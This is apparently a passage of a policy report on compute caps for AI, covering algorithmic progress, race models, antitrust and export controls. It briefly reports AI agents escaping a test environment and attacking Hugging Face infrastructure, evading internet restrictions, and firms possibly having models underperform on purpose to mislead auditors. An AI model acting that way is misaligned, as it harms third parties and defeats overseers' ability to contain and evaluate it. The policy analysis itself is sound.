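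Many of the experiments were small. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, typically because they were faster ways to calculate the same result, which researchers can check without training a whole model. Some of the nine still required many chips at once. For example, ZeRO, a technique for spreading a training run across many chips, needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

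Barnett then examined how many of these innovations would have been possible under hypothetical compute caps. Limiting total operations to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of them, as would limiting hardware to eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Half of the innovations took less than about 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of what MIRI would permit in a single run.

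Compute requirements are rising, though. The number of operations used to develop a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation, excluding those that need negligible compute, would take 10^24 FLOP. A cap that would not have hindered past research might therefore hinder future research. His figures also leave out failed experiments and the later work of confirming that an idea works in a large model. But the original experiments may have used more compute than they needed, since researchers with little compute would use it more carefully.

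The count treats all 36 innovations as equal. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that innovations differ greatly in value and that the most valuable ones depend on scale. They removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, cut compute by about a factor of eight, whereas multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a factor of 22.

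Unlike most other changes, the switch from LSTM to transformer gave larger efficiency gains at larger scales. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, which takes more compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the size of models in 2023 and got a factor of 352. A better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of data also helped larger models more. On a log scale, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains the researchers could reconstruct.

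If this is right, much of the measured growth in a came from growth in compute, and that part would stop if a cap froze compute. For a model trained with only 10^16 FLOP, the whole decade's progress may have amounted to a factor of about 20. A cap would also make some methods harder to discover, because their advantage shows only in large runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that some scale-dependent improvements gave small models little benefit or made them worse. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that the most important improvements needed scale, while those that work at any scale gave gains of up to 3.5-fold. If a cap lowered a from 3 to 2, the catch-up in the worked example would take nine years instead of 5.7.

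The evidence for this is thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated across several orders of magnitude, an extrapolation Ho calls heroic. They did not test improvements in data or innovations from after 2023.

The transformer partly reconciles the two studies. It took little compute to invent, as Barnett shows, and is most valuable in large models, as Gundlach and colleagues show. A run of 10^24 FLOP is large by the standards of 2017 or even 2020, so developers under such a cap would keep most of the transformer's benefits. They would lose the extra benefit of using it in training runs above the cap, along with any method that only helps at that scale.

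Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data outweighs nearly all the true algorithmic improvements of recent years. Ho finds this plausible. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, but the two designs are too similar to explain a gap that large. A cap on the size of training runs would not stop developers from filtering text or using existing models to write new training data. If Millidge is right, *a* would hold up better under a cap than the experiments with small transformers suggest.

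### AI systems that do the research

Automated research could raise *a* while compute stays fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models an AI developer with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips, on which AI systems do a growing share of the research. Tadepalli asks when progress would keep accelerating by itself even though new ideas get harder to find.

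In his model this requires two returns to both exceed 1. The efficiency return is the number of times the supply of automated research labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The tasks that AI cannot yet do set a ceiling on total research, however many AI workers there are, and the capability return is the number of times this ceiling doubles when cumulative effort doubles. A high value of one return cannot make up for a low value of the other. Having many AI workers is of little use if they all have to wait for humans, and AI systems that can do every task contribute little if the chips can only run a few of them.

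Tadepalli's modelled values are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both values exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations. That share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest, so the likelihood of the most dramatic scenario for a cap depends heavily on the disputed value of *a*.

Neither return depends on the number of chips, so in this model a smaller stock of chips delays the acceleration but cannot prevent it. But the model counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers, not the compute for their experiments and for training new models, which most proposed caps would restrict. Ho thinks a shortage of training compute would probably hold back such an acceleration, though he doesn't rule out the acceleration.

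### Substitutes for a large training run

A developer barred from training a larger model can still improve the one it has. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 is still about a year of frontier progress ahead of GPT-4.5 on the scale of Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI's review lists estimates that a single post-training method usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. The step to reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics tests roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would.

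This matters most for designs that let people keep and refine existing models. Under MIRI's agreement, the most capable system would at first be an existing frontier model with up to 10^23 FLOP of further training, rather than a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP. If that allowance were enough for a method at the low end of the range, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10^27. The separate limit on post-training restricts the number of operations, but better methods gain more capability from each operation, as they do in pretraining.

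Longer inference is another substitute for training compute. A reasoning model can spend more steps on a hard problem, and a user can run many attempts and keep the best. Neither counts towards a limit on training. The user pays for the extra computation on every task, so this is an expensive way to serve millions of customers, but a government or company with many chips and a few important problems might accept the cost. The cost also falls over time, and the AI Futures Project points out that people would keep making inference more efficient even during a complete pause in training.

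Distillation lets a small model learn from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the compute. A rule that counts only the operations used to train the small model leaves out almost all the compute involved. Counting the large model's compute as well would fix this in principle, and under a low cap no new model could then legally learn from a frontier model. But inspectors who count chips and hours cannot tell where the training text came from. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might also generate large amounts of data before a pause and train on it afterwards.

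Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities, but by itself it does not take the developer past its best model. Under a cap, it mainly speeds up the return to the old frontier.

### Training compute as a proxy for risk

These substitutes strengthen the objection that training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. MIRI concedes that nobody understands well how post-training and inference change the relationship between the two.

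Training compute is only a rough guide to capability. It explains just 32% of the differences in score across all the models studied by Mertens and colleagues. Even after allowing for release date, some models get 41 times as much out of their compute as others from the same developer. Two models trained with 10^24 FLOP can therefore differ in score as much as one trained with 10^24 FLOP and one trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The relation is much closer at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute.

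That finding supports using a cap to slow the frontier, but it comes from a period in which the compute of the best models grew about 5,000-fold. If a cap held everybody to the same number of operations, the remaining differences between models would come entirely from things the cap does not count. A binding cap would therefore make compute a worse guide to which models are dangerous.

Like Heim and Koessler, MIRI defends compute as a proxy for capability because capability tests come only after training. It adds that compute tracks capability better if research into new methods also stops, as its proposed agreement would require. This seems right, but the case for the proxy then depends on a second, more intrusive set of rules.

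Regulators could also correct the cap over time, and the AI Futures Project suggests that they use an index such as Epoch AI's to guide them. Ho and colleagues developed the method behind that index and tested on artificial data whether it could detect a sudden acceleration. It usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised false alarms in 38% of the trials in which the pace had not changed. Companies might make their models underperform on purpose, although the AI Futures Project expects that auditors could expose this by training the models further and using automated reviews of research records.

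A compute limit can also encourage developers to use less safe methods. Some ways of building AI are safer but less efficient, such as those that keep a model's reasoning readable to humans. Developers who use them give up more capability when compute is scarce. By contrast, the AI Futures Project notes that a limit on risk would give companies reason to agree on safer methods even if these were ten times less efficient.

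### Limiting runs compared with limiting research

In the formula, a cap on single runs holds C fixed and leaves developers free to raise a. It could even raise a somewhat, since the chips that would have trained the next large model become available for experiments. A cap on all research compute mainly affects a and does little to restrict the largest run. OpenAI's final training runs took about a tenth of its research spending in 2024, so a company whose research compute shrank fivefold could still do the same final runs if it gave them half of what was left. The compute left for its other research would shrink almost ninefold.

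How much this would lower a is uncertain. In Tadepalli's model, research slows by less than the cut in compute, because human researchers keep working and parallel projects partly duplicate each other. But he excludes experiments from the model, and the slowdown could be much larger if they are the bottleneck. Barnett's history of innovations that needed little compute suggests a smaller effect, while the work of Gundlach and colleagues suggests a larger one.

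The AI Futures Project modelled its own share limits, starting when AI has fully automated software engineering, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. The limits add most of their delay at low capability levels, plausibly because a constant percentage stretches every stage by a similar proportion, and the early stages would take longest even without limits. Once AI systems do most of the research and each stage takes weeks, the same proportion adds only weeks. This timing is a drawback because AI systems could help with safety research in the later stages.

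The group compared the share limits with a rule that lets AI systems do research only if they finished training at least nine months earlier. In the model, that rule permits faster progress than the share limits at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. It has its largest effect in scenarios where AI research would otherwise accelerate sharply. Starting the share limits before the Automated Coder milestone delays the milestone more than it lengthens the period after it.

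MIRI would also limit a by law, by banning research into more efficient methods. Inspectors would check that monitored runs use only methods from a list of those that existed before the agreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives reasons to think the ban could work. The people able to advance the frontier probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and criminal penalties would deter many of them, as well as their investors. Work on scale-dependent methods would need enough compute to attract notice. But AI systems may come to do most AI research, and they are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers, especially if they can run on consumer hardware.

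## What a cap does to races between developers and between countries

A cap that slows every developer equally leaves their order unchanged, so no developer loses customers to a rival by obeying it. Whether developers would also stop racing is less clear, and depends on how much a developer gains by being first and what other ways they have to compete once they can't add compute.

### A race in which safety costs speed

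*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

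Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win by choosing just under s − Δ. The runner-up gains by doing so when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), its expected payoff from letting the leader win. This is true whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity (e) of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40%. With a lead of 0.1 and the same enmity, the risk is 80%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, calls this a race to the bottom on safety, since each firm that cuts safety to improve its chances encourages its competitors to do the same.

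A shared cap could make this worse. If the leader is ahead because of compute, the cap shrinks Δ, and in this model a closer race is more dangerous. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the risk rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and inspections under a cap might well spread that information. But the model consists of a single choice and doesn't include the passage of time, so it can't represent a cap's main benefit, which is time to make AI safer.

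Some experimental evidence favours a cap. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race in which unsafe development was faster. Participants who had fallen behind chose it more often, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. If companies behave similarly, a cap that keeps followers close to the leader would make them less reckless. But a stylised game is very different from decision-making in a company, and a cap could still make the leader more reckless.

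### Private prizes and a shared danger

In some race models, a disaster hurts only the developer who causes it. In *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, careless developers move faster than careful ones but risk losing their own gains. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead assumes that a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake. It models three labs progressing from the Automated Coder milestone to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's compute doubles every six months. A lab chooses what share to spend on capability research, puts 5% into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, while safety knowledge accumulates over time and makes every later stage less dangerous.

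Gan asks how much risk an extra month of delay must remove before a lab accepts it. The answer has three terms:

required risk reduction = r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

The first term is the labs' impatience, a discount rate r of 0.25% a month. The second arises because each of the N labs counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The third comes from the prize and depends on κ, which measures how strongly an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning it, and π, the prize's share of everything at stake. With κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the terms are 0.25%, 0.5% and 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month in total. If one rule binds every lab, no lab's odds change and the labs together count all of the danger, so only the 0.25% remains.

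| Modelled case | Share of compute for capability research | Months to the end of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule, chosen for the labs' joint payoff | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| One lab at 0.06%, rivals respond | 35% at the rivals | – | 57% |
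| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The first row is an assumption. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. Half may be too low for some companies. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to things other than serving paying customers.

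If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but the gain shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The result also depends on delay making AI safer. If labs learned nothing about safety in the meantime, delay would only prolong the exposure to dangerous systems, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Someone who thinks safety research makes little progress without more capable models to study should expect much less from a cap than Gan does.

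Rules that require more safety work reduce the risk of catastrophe less than rules that also limit speed. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises to 25%, racing labs increase capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute. The probability of catastrophe falls to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limits capability research. The White House accord has the same weakness in the model.

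Gan's common rule limits a share of growing compute, whereas a cap in FLOP is a fixed amount. By month 69, 0.06% of a lab's compute is more than its entire stock at the start. Gan does not model a fixed limit, but the equations imply that freezing research compute at its starting level would stretch the 18 months to about 32, and freezing it at a fifth of that level would stretch them to about 71. On these assumptions, a fixed cap can be far less severe than 0.06% sounds and still produce the same delay.

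### Where the competition goes

In Gan's model, labs can compete only through their research share, so a rule that fixes the share ends the race. Under a cap on training runs, real developers could still race for better methods and data. They would bid more for private data and for the researchers who find those methods, and they would have more reason to hide what they find. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will promote secrecy even without a cap, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

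Which companies gain depends on what the cap limits. MIRI's design favours the leader, because its existing model stays in use while a follower would have to match it with a small fraction of the compute. An equal research allowance for every company favours followers, because the leader can use its additional chips only to serve customers. A limit on the share of its chips that each company can use for research preserves existing ratios, so a company with four times as many chips still has four times the research compute, which in Gan's model means twice the speed.

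Open-weight developers, who publish the parameters of their models, usually trail the frontier. If a cap stops the frontier from advancing, their models soon compare better with closed ones, and fewer customers have reason to pay for a closed model. But many of these developers train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, so they also lose a source of progress. Under a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP, some could no longer train models as large as those they have already released.

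Openness could also slow the race. If every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead of the others, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to. Gan notes that actual practice is far from this ideal. Releases come late, labs keep research private, and foreign rivals read what they publish. Most open-weight releases also share a finished model rather than the methods behind it.

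### The dropped pledge and the pauses of 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. This is early evidence of how companies treat restraint when their rivals are not bound by it, and it fits the race models, in which a lab that slows down alone lowers its odds of winning. But Anthropic had never had to make a large sacrifice to keep the promise, so dropping it shows only how large a sacrifice the company expected a pause to require.

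The pauses followed security failures. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, slowed its broader development and stopped work on its next model, Astra, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic said that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In late September, after another agent got past its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models, according to the Associated Press.

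There is no public sign that rivals slowed in response to OpenAI's pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, as Reuters reported, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later. But a company finishes most of a model's training well before its release, so these dates show little about how much training rivals did during the pause. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not endorse the calls for a slowdown. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* reports his view that labs already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour, since consumers will not buy a dangerous product.

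These cases are weak tests of a cap. The pauses were short and covered only part of the companies' training. OpenAI's two weeks would be less than 3% of the 18 months in Gan's race. OpenAI and Anthropic each had incidents of their own to deal with, so pausing at about the same time is no evidence that one followed the other. No rule bound anyone else, and outsiders could not measure whether rivals used the time to get ahead.

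Theory doesn't predict much effect from such small pauses either. In Gan's model, rivals respond to slight restraint by slowing down if the prize is large relative to their other stakes, and by speeding up if it is small. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary, where they don't change pace. When one lab cuts its research almost to zero, the others cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their compute, but the limit still achieves only 27% of what it would if it bound all three labs.

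### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

A voluntary cap that covered every company would avoid this problem, but it might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from unreasonably restraining trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal in themselves, and judge others by a "rule of reason" that weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output, in which case a safety argument would probably not save it. A court would see an agreement to invest jointly in safety research very differently if each company still set its own timetable, but such an agreement would not be a cap.

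Lawyers disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies had hurt their own case by talking about slowing down, when they could have presented delays as a side effect of shared safety protocols. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that existing doctrine protects them. Safety standards can break the law if companies agree not to exceed them. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to do better than the law required on emissions technology.

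US officials have offered little help so far. In December 2024, the antitrust agencies withdrew *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, the government's guidance on permissible cooperation. *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that a consultation on new guidelines closed in May without a replacement. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said the combination of regulation and an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also worry that an exemption would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

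Other officials say that no exemption is necessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, former head of the antitrust division, as saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. It also notes that the government's model for such cooperation, a 2014 statement on sharing information about cyber threats, may not cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. A compute cap among companies would be that kind of agreement. Amodei concedes that his second step, coordination among companies in democracies, may need government mediation or waivers. If Congress imposed a cap by law, the companies would not have to agree with each other, which is one reason to prefer legislation to a voluntary pact.

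### How long a country can stop alone

A country's law binds only its own developers. Many people who favour racing see competition between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing sacrifices safety for speed, that its advocates may overestimate the benefits, and that it makes the other side more likely to race. If the last point is right, a country's restraint might influence its rival, but a government considering stopping alone still needs to know how long it can wait to see whether it does.

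Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates this from two sources of progress. The follower does its own research, which adds a to its capability each month. It also learns from the leader, for example by copying published methods or training on the outputs of the leader's models. This diffusion closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, the gap G then shrinks at the rate

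dG/dt = −(a + δG)

The solution is G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ. It reaches zero after

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops, and T* is the catch-up time. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, its speed was a + δG₀, so it was G₀/(a + δG₀) months behind. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives

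T*/lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

Catch-up takes longer than the lag because the follower has less to copy as the gap narrows. Suppose the follower is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up, a ratio of 2. Then u is about 3.9, so diffusion accounts for about 80% of the follower's progress when the leader stops, and δ is about 13% a month. A follower that kept its original speed would catch up in six months, but in the model 31% of the gap remains at that point. Closing the rest takes another six months, and by the end the follower is moving at a fifth of its original speed.

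Nobody has measured u. Gan infers it from two AI Futures Project estimates, the twelve months and a lag of four to eight months. A four-month lag gives a u of 15.8, and an eight-month lag gives 1.4. ChinaTalk's similar estimates imply a u of about 4.5. By contrast, if the lag is six months, the six-month catch-up that Scher and colleagues expect would mean that China learns nothing from the American frontier, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence of distillation. The disagreement about how long the United States could safely pause is therefore largely about how much Chinese progress depends on the United States.

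A leader that slows down instead of stopping keeps its lead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's full model, where compute grows and AI speeds up research, the leader must devote at least about 0.85% of its compute to capability research to stay ahead. At 0.06%, the share that was best for the three labs, a foreign rival would overtake them after 13.6 months. If the leader devotes 5% to safety research and must stay ahead, the best constant share for capability research is 2.5%. The probability of catastrophe is still 57%, because the follower's own development is also dangerous.

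### Domestic rules that raise global risk

Gan also tests rules like those the AI Futures Project proposed for the United States, assuming that the rival races at full speed throughout. The probabilities below come from the model and count a catastrophe in either country. In the first column of probabilities, the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country completes the period, perhaps because that country uses its AI to protect the world. In the second, each country remains a danger until it completes the period itself.

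| Rule in the leading country | Danger ends at the first arrival | Both countries run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with continued safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% capability research, 25% safety research | 41% | 86% |
| Research may use only older models | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |

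Two of the rules, the risk ceiling and the lag on research models, raise the risk above 80%. With no foreign rival, they would lower it from 75%, to 65% with the ceiling and to 68% with the lag. They backfire because of when they slow the leader down. A risk ceiling hardly restricts the early stages and becomes strict near the end, when systems are most dangerous. The leader then spends a long time at high capability while the follower catches up, so two countries run very dangerous systems at once. The follower's contribution to the risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47. Limits on compute shares instead spread the delay over the whole period.

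In Gan's model, the late timing of risk limits, which the AI Futures Project values, is therefore a disadvantage if a rival is close behind. Regulators who cannot count on China to show restraint would have a reason to choose a simple compute limit instead.

The result depends on several assumptions. Gan gives the follower a fixed programme, so it neither responds to the leader's restraint nor becomes more cautious as the danger grows. The follower also learns about safety half as fast as the leader. Three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the second half of the capability scale, which counts against any rule that lengthens the last stage. The result also depends on the assumption about when the danger ends. If both countries run to completion, the lag on research models lowers the risk only from 99% to 97%, and the ceiling makes almost no difference.

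The AI Futures Project also describes a more flexible ceiling than the one Gan tests, set at what the United States could achieve alone and relaxed if China accelerated. In its worked example, this lowers the probability of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while the United States stays ahead. That figure is a judgement, but a ceiling that regulators raise as the rival catches up would avoid at least part of the problem in Gan's simulation. It would also permit more risk just when the systems are most dangerous.

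### The case for stopping first

Supporters of American restraint, such as the AI Futures Project, have reasons beyond the size of the lead. The group argues that China might adopt similar rules because it also wants AI to be safe, and that experience with domestic rules would help negotiators design an international agreement later. If Chinese dominance became imminent, the United States could speed up again. The group's strongest point is that American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a determined state, so a race to superhuman AI could put the result in China's hands almost immediately. A country that slowed its research while rushing to improve security might end up with a larger lead when it matters most.

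Gan's numbers support the emphasis on security. Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. The leader can then pause for about 15 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 29% to 18%. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months to the catch-up time. Gan does not address what such measures would cost or whether they would work.

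*America First* starts from the claim that only the United States can currently produce a frontier model, and asks whether the country could therefore set the pace alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that AI safety has too small an effect on the race to matter. That may be true of testing and reporting rules, which use little of a company's compute, but it can't be true of every cap, since a severe enough limit would let a follower overtake the leader within about a year even on the AI Futures Project's assumptions.

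An agreement with China would mainly allow a longer pause. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% probability of catastrophe, only slightly less than the 29% when the leader pauses alone. But a leader pausing alone has to stop after 12 months or lose its lead, whereas two countries pausing together can continue. If both pause for 24 months, the probability is 7% if the danger ends with the first country to arrive. If the danger continues, the probability is still 79%, because the follower eventually goes through the dangerous period with less safety knowledge. In that case, the follower would also have to improve its safety research for an agreement to reduce the risk by much.

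### Export controls as a one-sided cut

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are the closest real case of a one-sided compute reduction, although they slow the growth of China's stock of chips and don't limit how much compute a Chinese developer may use.

The controls have coincided with a large gap in compute between the United States and China, and a much smaller gap in capability. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. The compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold each year, so a ninefold gap corresponds to about 16 months of growth, yet ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers only six to seven months behind. DeepSeek-R1 took less than 1% of the compute of Grok 4. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese researchers as "incredibly inventive, even with access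 to far less computing power".

This suggests that a developer can partly make up for scarce compute, but it's unclear how much. Chinese developers had American models to learn from, and some had smuggled chips, while American companies use much of their compute to serve customers. No one knows how capable Chinese models would be without the controls. A cap on American developers would work differently, because the leaders would have no one ahead of them to copy. If every country accepted the same cap, followers would also lose the chance to learn from more advanced models.

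The chip figures also cast some doubt on the twelve-month catch-up. In Gan's model, a country with a ninth of the leader's compute and equally good researchers would do its own research about a third as fast as the leader. To reproduce the twelve months, Gan had to assume a follower whose own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed, which corresponds to less than 2% of the leader's compute. In Gan's cases with a stronger follower that is still six months behind, the follower catches up in 9.1 months if its own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed, and in 7.6 months at 42%. A follower at about a third would fall between the two, so the United States would have eight or nine months to pause on its own.

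## Announcing a cap and lowering it in steps

A cap changes behaviour before it takes effect. Diplomats take months or years to negotiate a treaty, and legislators debate bills in public, so developers and governments will know long in advance that a cap is coming. They can use the time to bring training runs forward, buy chips, build sites that inspectors do not know about, and lobby for exemptions for what they already own. Economists call these responses anticipation effects.

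### The last run before the deadline

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and plans a training run the size of Grok 4's, and a cap will forbid such runs from a known date. Epoch AI put Grok 4's run at 246 million H100-hours and $490 million, or about $2 per H100-hour, so it would take the developer 102 days. If the cap starts sooner than that, the developer can rent extra chips, but its rivals want them too. Assume that rented chips cost twice the normal price with 60 days' notice and four times with 30.

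Let V be what the developer expects to earn from the model while the cap lasts, C the normal cost of the run, R the extra cost of finishing in time, and p the probability that the cap takes effect on schedule. If the cap falls through, the developer could have trained the model later at the normal price, so it has wasted R. Rushing therefore pays if

p × (V − C) > R

With V at $1.5 billion, the model is worth about $1 billion more than it costs.

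| Notice | H100s needed | Extra cost of rushing | When rushing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 57,000 | none | Always |
| 60 days | 171,000 | $0.2 billion | If the cap is at least 20% likely |
| 30 days | 342,000 | just over $1 billion | Never |

All the inputs except the chip-hours and the normal cost are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact numbers. Half a year's notice lets the developer finish at no extra cost. With 60 days' notice, a one-in-five chance of a cap is enough to start a rush, so a credible rumour could start one. Very short notice prevents the rush but favours any developer that is halfway through a large run on the day.

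The treatment of existing models can matter even more than the length of notice. The example assumes that people may keep using any model finished before the deadline. If the exemption covers only models finished before the announcement, V falls to zero and nobody rushes, however long the notice. Nobody rushes either if developers have to withdraw their large models when the cap starts. With 180 days' notice, the developer would have the model for 78 days before withdrawing it. If the $1.5 billion were spread evenly over a three-year cap, the developer would earn about $107 million in that time, far less than the model cost. An exemption for runs already under way would be the worst choice, because developers would start as many as they could just before the deadline and take their time finishing them afterward.

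Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, which makes their agreement easier to accept but gives developers a strong reason to rush to finish new ones first. An early cut-off date would remove that incentive. Developers could prove that a model existed on that date by depositing a digital fingerprint of its parameters with the regulator. They would still object that they had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on runs that were legal when they began, and a government whose companies were behind would object to making their disadvantage permanent.

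Competition makes the rush worse. A developer that misses the deadline has to compete for years against rivals that met it, so each has more to lose when the others hurry. Developers are also likely to skimp on safety tests for the models that will remain the strongest in use. If one of those models were dangerous, a limit on training would no longer be enough. *The Closing Window* points out that governments would then have to monitor even small clusters that could run it, and that never training such a model would cost far less.

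### The green paradox

In 2008 the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn described the same problem in climate policy and called it the green paradox. The owner of an oil field can sell a barrel today and invest the money, or sell it later. The two choices are worth the same to the owner when the price, minus the cost of extraction, rises at the rate of interest. A law that limits oil use from a future date shrinks the later market, so owners sell more beforehand. The price falls, and people burn more oil in the years before the law takes effect.

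There is some evidence that this happens. Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, studied the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions but never became law. On days in 2009 and 2010 when a prediction market's odds of the bill passing rose, oil futures prices fell for contracts of every length up to two years. The researchers calculate that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption by 2 to 4% in the short run. The debate alone raised it by one to three days' worth of world consumption.

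Falling prices do not always lead to more pollution, though. *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) examined the US Acid Rain Program, which became law in 1990 and began to limit sulphur dioxide from power plants in 1995. Coal prices fell in between, as the theory predicts, but power plants as a whole did not burn significantly more coal or switch to dirtier coal. Most bought coal under long contracts and had to meet local demand for electricity, so they could not respond much to temporarily lower prices. Plants with more freedom in the coal market did burn more. In states where regulators had to approve each plant's compliance plan in advance, plants switched to cleaner coal early.

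Critics also point to an opposite effect, where companies that expect demand to shrink invest less in new wells and mines, reducing supply.

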